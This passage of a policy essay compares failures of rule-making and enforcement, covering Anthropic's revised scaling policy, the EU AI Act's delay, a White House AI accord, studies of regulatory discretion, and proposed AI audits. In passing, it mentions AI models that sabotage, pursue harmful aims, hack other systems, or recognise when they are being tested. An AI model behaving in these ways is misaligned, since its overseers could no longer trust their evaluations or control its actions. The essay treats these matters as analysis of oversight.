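However, it was not obvious in February 2026 that the pause was about to take effect. Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating junior research. Reaching that threshold would have required the third level's security, which the company already had, and a written case that identified the main risks from models pursuing harmful aims of their own and explained how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic had just published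 a report on the danger of sabotage by its newest model. No public evidence shows that the old policy would have stopped a model that the new one allowed.

Internal documents could settle more of this. If Anthropic's engineers had worked out what fourth-level security would take, and concluded that no single company could achieve it, before a model came near the threshold, misjudgement would be the better explanation. If the drafting began after private tests suggested that a forthcoming model would trigger a pause, the critics would have a strong case. It would also help to know whether anyone at the company proposed keeping the pause with more realistic safeguards, and why the proposal failed. Version 3.0 provides for an outside review roughly once a year, but the reviewers only have to check whether Anthropic follows its procedures, not why it changed them.

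Anthropic's future conduct will also be evidence. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model but an inadequate case for safety, and it delays despite a real disadvantage to itself, that will count against the view that it drops constraints when they become burdensome. Much depends on who decides whether Anthropic is ahead, and under version 3.0 Anthropic makes that decision itself.

The full-compliance test is little help here, because a company that can rewrite its rule before breaking it may comply fully with every version. It does not need to deceive an inspector or win over a council, since it sets the rule itself. Anthropic changed the rule openly and gave its reasons, and openness may be the only check on a rule of this kind.

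### Neighbours with gaps in their walls

Anthropic's argument about competitors rests on *marginal risk*, the extra danger that one company's system adds to the danger already there. If ten owners along a riverbank have no flood walls, an owner who builds one alone wastes his money, because the water still comes in through his neighbours' land. Leaving his own stretch open therefore adds almost no risk. But the same is true for all ten owners, so if each of them reasons this way, the town has no wall and nobody in particular is to blame.

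Each owner's reasoning is sound, so such problems usually need a council. Anthropic agrees, and recommends that third parties oversee all the leading developers. In the meantime, if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, which must also describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. A company might overestimate how careless its rivals are, because that would excuse its own gap.

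OpenAI made a narrower exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

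The two companies therefore start from different defaults. OpenAI's requirements stood until a competitor made a specific kind of release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's version 3.0 requires a delay only when certain facts about competitors hold, and some of those facts, such as what a rival will soon develop, are hard for outsiders to check. This makes OpenAI's exception easier to police, but it could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in response to one another. One company's release with weak safeguards might justify an OpenAI release with slightly stronger ones that still fell short of OpenAI's earlier requirements, and a third company with a similar clause could then adjust to OpenAI.

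### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union temporarily weakened its AI Act by postponing the law's heaviest duties. These duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses people for credit, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. They require providers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus made the change. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

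| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. The act sets general requirements, which European standards bodies were to turn into detailed specifications that companies could follow to show they complied. Several governments had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law and make European firms more competitive.

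Industry had asked for much the same thing. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the act before it was fully in force. They also mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in the company. They acknowledge that most work on capture by AI companies comes from campaign groups and other civil society organisations, which have their own positions to defend.

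This record meets more of Carpenter and Moss's standard than many allegations of capture do. The policy moved towards what the companies wanted, and they had openly pushed for that. It is still hard to show that their lobbying caused the delay, because the standards really were late and the Commission might have delayed without any lobbying. Birhane and colleagues point to investigations that found technology companies had outsized influence on the writing of standards. That is a reason to ask whether anyone slowed the work down, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

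The design of the delay is better evidence of the reasons for it. The Commission first proposed that the duties should begin a set time after the standards were ready, with the new dates only as a final limit, which closely fits its stated reason for the delay. The final law has fixed dates, which give companies certainty and prevent further slippage if the standards are late again. But the duties won't start early if the standards are finished by the spring of 2027. Lawmakers also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, which the companies' letter had not requested. On the public evidence, the delay looks like a real administrative failure that industry used to get part of what it wanted.

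If faulty software wrongly rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person will have no claim under these duties, even though everyone involved may have obeyed the act. Under the test, the fault would then lie in the rule, and the politics of its starting date would explain that fault.

### The White House accord

The newest American rule for AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no outside enforcer. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long, and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

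The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

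Outside auditors would improve on a system in which developers mostly judge themselves. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The quoted terms don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop, or a penalty for ignoring the accord. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories did accept that governments might later turn the steps into law.

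Companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, so what happens after the signing matters more than the text. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on the risks and opportunities of AI due in 120 days. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet.

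These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. By February, outsiders should be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and whether its committee has met. They may not learn what the auditor found, because the reports go to the company's own board and the quoted terms don't require publication.

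## Why repairing one kind of failure can worsen the other

If a company that signed the White House accord turns out to have hired a lenient auditor, the obvious response is to give auditors a detailed checklist and penalise any company that fails it. That would make a false report harder to write, but it could also lead companies to focus on whatever is on the list, including items that have little to do with the danger.

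Wijen's *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014) argues this is a general problem. He studied voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label, and developed Bromley and Powell's worry that closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends.

### The cost of strict rules

Wijen calls a field opaque if outsiders have trouble seeing what people in it do and what effects this has. A shopper can't tell from a banana how the grower treated the workers, for example. His argument runs roughly as follows:

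1. In an opaque field, many people adopt a standard in name only. Some cheat because nobody can see them, and others don't know what they are supposed to do.
2. To get real compliance, the standard's authors need concrete rules that are the same for everyone, strong rewards and penalties, and training in approved practices.
3. The problems in such fields have many interacting causes and differ from place to place.
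4. A concrete, uniform rule deals with only some of the causes and suits only some of the places. It also stops people who know a better local solution from using it.
5. The measures that secure compliance therefore make it less likely that compliance will achieve the goal.

Many standards, for instance, ban child labour outright, but in a very poor region, a family that loses a child's earnings may no longer be able to pay for school. Fairtrade also required small farmers to join cooperatives, which reportedly made it easier for some cocoa bosses to exploit the farmers. Wijen takes these examples largely from a report by critics of Fairtrade, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

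Some invented numbers show how far the argument goes. Suppose that a standard's total benefit is the share of farms that comply, multiplied by how much of the possible benefit each of them gets from complying:

| Rule | Farms that comply | Benefit at each complying farm | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Moderate | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 38% |

Moving from the loose rule to the moderate one widens the gap between means and ends, as Wijen predicts, but still does more good than harm. Moving on to the strict rule is harmful overall. His argument gives a reason to think that strictness has a drawback, but we would have to measure compliance and results to find out when it outweighs the benefits.

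He also limits the argument to opaque fields. In athletics, he says, a few rules are enough, and strict drug tests need not interfere with fair play. Millbridge's flood wall is similar, because anyone with a measuring pole can check its height, and a higher wall keeps more water out. So the town can send a stricter inspector without much risk of making the rule worse.

### Wijen's remedies

Wijen thinks that three remedies can reduce the trade-off, although none removes it.

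One remedy is to work out a rule's side effects before adopting it, using simulations or scenarios. In a very poor region, this might show that limiting children's working hours and requiring employers to provide schooling would do better than banning child labor. Another is to get people to share the standard's goal by selecting applicants carefully, training them and letting them learn from one another. People who share the goal need fewer detailed rules, so those who set the standard can give them more discretion. Wijen admits that purely self-interested firms are unlikely to adopt the goal as their own.

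His last remedy combines a few universal principles with different versions of the standard for different conditions. A small fishery in a developing country with few catch records might need a different version from a large fishery with plenty of data.

These suggestions are sensible, but Wijen's paper is theoretical and doesn't test them. Separate versions also give firms a new way to evade the rules, since a firm has a reason to claim it belongs under the easiest version. New York's employers could already decide for themselves whether the hiring law covered them. Someone independent would have to assign firms to versions, and firms would then have a reason to win that person over.

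### Can an empty promise become a real one?

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object that Wijen combines two ideas that don't belong together. The idea of a gap between policy and practice comes from a theory about how organisations win acceptance, in which a policy matters for what it means to people. The idea of a gap between means and ends concerns the technical question of whether a method works. This second idea also assumes a fixed goal, but they argue that people often discover their goals along the way, partly by seeing what means they have.

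This is mainly a dispute about how to build theories. A regulator can accept that the two gaps have different explanations and still find that closing one widens the other. The point about goals matters more in practice, because a rule can't miss its purpose if the people who wrote it never agreed on one. For a harm such as a flood or a stolen AI model, people usually agree enough about the goal to judge whether a rule meets it.

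Haack and Schoeneborn also object that Wijen's picture is static. A company may adopt a policy for show and later have to follow it, because critics can hold managers to what they have promised in public. Haack and Schoeneborn describe such managers as "morally entrapped". On this view, empty compliance can be a stage on the way to real compliance, and a regulator who punishes it too early might discourage companies from making promises at all. Wijen partly agrees, since he cites research suggesting that symbolic adoption tends to become more substantial over time.

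The promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit led to published safety frameworks, including some from companies that had not had one before. But Anthropic's public promise to pause did not bind it once it decided that pausing alone would be a mistake. Public criticism seems to work best when companies can keep a promise without giving up much, so it is a poor substitute for enforcement when keeping a promise could make a company lose its lead.

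### When a rule is easy to change

If strict, uniform rules fit badly, one alternative is to give officials more discretion and revise the rules often, which is a good response to misjudged risks. Lowbank's council would have been safer if its engineers had reviewed the height of the wall every few years and had the power to raise it.

But every review is also a chance to lobby. Suppose the builders have a one-in-ten chance of persuading the council to weaken the rule at each review, and the reviews are independent. Over ten reviews, their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A later review might restore the old height, but the builders will attend every review, while the residents, for the reasons Stigler gave, will probably lose interest.

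Discretion carries a similar risk. An inspector who chooses which walls to visit can concentrate on the worst builders, but she can also leave her friends alone. A fixed rota prevents this favouritism but wastes many of her visits on builders who have done nothing wrong. Whether the rota is better depends on how she would have chosen, and an experiment in Gujarat helps to answer that question for one regulator.

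### Pollution inspectors who chose where to go

Auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported more honestly once polluters could no longer choose them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator on its own inspections. They had it inspect some plants more often, but did not let it choose where the extra inspections went.

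According to J-PAL, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of the 960 plants in the sample to a treatment group and the other 479 to a comparison group. Each treatment plant was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three inspections a year on average. One engineer and one scientist carried out each inspection.

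The number of inspections more than doubled, but plants in the treatment group complied only slightly better. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, because random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose itself.

To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of giving the regulator less choice over where to inspect, the researchers modeled mathematically how it picks plants. In the model, half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

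The threefold difference is an estimate from the model, and the experiment did not measure it directly. The model assumes that the regulator chooses which plants to inspect to cut pollution as much as it can, so it cannot show whether the regulator had other motives. The pattern of visits is some evidence against capture, since officials who wanted to protect the worst polluters would be unlikely to inspect them most. It doesn't rule out corruption, because an inspector who wanted bribes would also visit the plants with the most to hide.

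Random assignment therefore helped in one Gujarat experiment and did little in the other. Randomly assigning auditors took the choice away from polluters, who had been picking lenient ones, while randomly assigning inspections removed discretion that officials seem to have been using fairly well. Before removing discretion, reformers should find out who has it and how they use it.

Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Better monitoring would improve officials' decisions without removing their discretion. It would also make favouritism easier to spot, because outsiders could compare the readings with the list of plants that inspectors visited.

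### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

The evidence on international treaties is a reason to be careful about reading Wijen's argument as a case for lighter enforcement wherever a problem is complicated. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

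Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty feature within negotiators' control that Hoffman and colleagues found likely to make those weaker kinds of treaty more effective. This bears on Wijen's argument because human rights and the environment are opaque by his definition, and because the review examined treaties' effects as well as governments' compliance. If strict enforcement usually defeated a treaty's purpose in such fields, enforcement should not have come out as the most promising feature.

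This is still fairly weak evidence that enforcement is the cause. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and then those treaties would do better even if nobody used the penalties. The review also found that successful treaties seemed to work more by changing what governments regard as normal than through slow legal processes. That fits Haack and Schoeneborn's view that a commitment can change the people who make it. The review doesn't show what happens when a treaty with strong penalties is based on a mistaken idea of the problem.

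### Choosing a repair

A repair that suits one diagnosis can be useless or harmful under another:

| Diagnosis | Suitable repair | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designers misjudged the risk | Gather better evidence and revise the rule | If targets were cheating, they ignore the new rule too, and the revision gives them a chance to weaken it |
| Targets hid their breaches | Independent inspection and higher penalties | If the rule was wrong, people follow a bad rule more closely |
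| Targets met only the letter of the rule | Rewrite the rule, or let officials judge by its purpose | If the targets acted in good faith, they can no longer tell what the law requires |
| Targets won over the officials | Limit contact with the industry and reduce discretion | If the officials were honest, they lose information and the freedom to use it well |
| Targets controlled the evidence | Pay someone independent to measure the risk | If the industry's figures were accurate, the public pays for them twice |
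| Targets could not comply | Money, training and more time | If they were cheating, they get paid for it |

Some wrong repairs do more harm than others. Paying twice for accurate river readings wastes money, while enforcing the EU's original fuel targets more strictly would probably have raised emissions. When the diagnosis is uncertain, it makes sense to start with a repair that would do little damage if it turned out to be wrong. Independent measurement is often such a repair, and it can also help show which kind of failure it is.

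However, in the valley where builders cheated on a wall that was already too low, either repair alone prevented few floods. An official who started with one and saw little improvement might conclude that the diagnosis was wrong and abandon a repair that would have worked when combined with the other.

### What four AI proposals would repair

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers. Audits mainly address concealed breaches. If a company says it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, an auditor can ask for the records and check. An audit helps much less when the safety plan itself is too weak. Unless the auditor can also judge the plan, a company that faithfully tests for the wrong danger could pass.

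Wijen's trade-off probably applies here too. An auditor needs definite criteria, because "the company manages its risks well" is too vague to check. But companies that expect an audit have a reason to promise only what they can easily document, such as holding a monthly meeting, and to avoid promises that require judgement. One possible remedy is for the auditor to report separately on whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan seems adequate, with penalties only for failing to follow it. Much also depends on who picks and pays the auditor.

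California's proposed registry of AI auditors addresses the quality of the auditors. A public list would let people see who the auditors are and give the state a place to record complaints, which should discourage outright frauds. It would not by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list. In Gujarat, the threat of being struck off did not keep auditors honest. A registry would be more useful if the state also used it to assign auditors.

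A third idea is to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators address information capture because they can see results that a company would otherwise leave out. They might also notice a problem months before a model's release, when it is easier to fix.

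Embedding evaluators in a company has two weaknesses. First, people who spend every day with the company's engineers may come to think like them, as Kwak feared bank supervisors did. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but newcomers take time to understand a laboratory's systems, so frequent moves would lose some of the knowledge that embedding is meant to provide. Second, if evaluators need the company's permission to publish a finding or tell a regulator, their work can improve the company's knowledge without constraining what it does.

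The other weakness is that access does not remove every kind of ignorance. Rost worries about models that recognise when they are being tested, and about overseers who come to rely on an AI system in their own work. An evaluator working inside a company can see what it keeps secret but may understand the model no better than the company does.

The European Commission can address drift in the AI Act's thresholds by amending them. If 10²⁵ operations no longer identifies the models that matter, the Commission can change the number without waiting for a new law, which would take much longer. The European Parliament or the governments in the Council can block the change, normally within three months, which gives some protection if the Commission comes under an industry's influence.

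The Commission can use this power to raise the threshold as well as lower it. Developers whose models take more computation to train each year will have good arguments for raising it, and some will be right, since a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. The Commission would also have to rely heavily on developers to learn which models are dangerous. It could reduce the risk of capture by publishing the evidence for each change and by requiring stronger evidence to exempt models than to include them. Changing the threshold would not stop a developer from understating how much computation it used.

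These proposals could make it much easier to check whether a company has kept its promises and whether its estimates are sound. But none of them by itself sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop, so someone would still have to decide how to respond to the findings.

### Which failure is likelier in AI

We have good reason to expect AI governance to fail through misjudgement. The technology changes faster than most laws, and regulators are trying to write rules for abilities that don't exist yet. Honesty doesn't protect against dangers that nobody has recognised, and even a developer with every reason to be careful can be wrong about its own system, as OpenAI seems to have been when it expected its agents to stay isolated.

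The reasons to expect evasion and capture are just as easy to find. A handful of companies have a great deal of money at stake, and Stigler expected an industry in that situation to obtain regulation that favors it. Much of their work is secret. They also compete closely, so a precaution that delays a release causes the company a measurable loss, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries, seems to offer a way to weigh these reasons. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasoning, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Its list of 24 risks included "governance failure", and 155 of the specialists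 said they had expertise in it.

Saeri and colleagues report that, if governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, the probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 is about 14 per cent from governance failure and 16.6 per cent from competition between developers.

The 14 per cent figure is the average probability that the specialists gave to governance failure causing a catastrophe, which the study defined as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to things like democracy. Someone certain that governance will fail could still give a low figure if they expected the harm to be smaller. Adding up the figures for the 24 risks would also be misleading, because a single disaster might involve several of them. For example, a cyberattack that killed a million people because a company had rushed and a regulator had been slow could count under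 at least three headings.

The figures also describe beliefs, with no record of similar events to check them against. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do, and that those who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Opinions varied widely, and one specialist put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 per cent.

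The study's main limitation as evidence of which failure is likelier is that it defines governance failure as inadequate rules and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development". That sounds most like misjudgement or drift, but a rule can also fall behind because companies lobbied against updating it. The panel was not asked to choose between these explanations, and the published comments include both. One specialist wrote that companies which use lobbying to undermine regulation should bear far more of the responsibility, while others stressed how quickly AI's abilities were outrunning oversight.

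The specialists in the study gave most of the responsibility for managing AI risks to developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition could weaken both groups' efforts at once, because it puts developers that take precautions at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules. If so, the two lists of reasons can't simply be weighed against each other, because the causes interact. Fast change means that rules need frequent revision, and competition makes companies try harder to influence each revision.

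Rost ran into a similar difficulty when he rated six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading laboratories. Oversight tended to be weaker where the AI was more capable. That might be because capable systems are harder to understand, or because the institutions governing them are weaker for other reasons. For example, the companies themselves made their commitments voluntary. Rost acknowledges that one analyst's ratings of six cases can't separate the two explanations.

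It is easier to predict how a particular rule might fail than how AI governance as a whole might. Some rules require things that developers already know how to do but find expensive, such as guarding a model's parameters against theft or reporting an incident within three days. These rules are more likely to fail through evasion, and strict, uniform enforcement suits them because an outsider can check most of what they require. Other rules require someone to recognise a danger that nobody has seen before, such as an ability that appears only when hundreds of agents work together. These are more likely to fail through misjudgement, and a detailed checklist could increase that risk by drawing attention to the dangers of the previous model.

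For rules of the latter kind, discretion is probably unavoidable, so the practical problem is how to make sure officials use it honestly. An official can still be wrong even if she has to publish her reasons and gets her evidence from someone the developers don't pay. But others can see what she relied on and use it as the starting point for the next revision.
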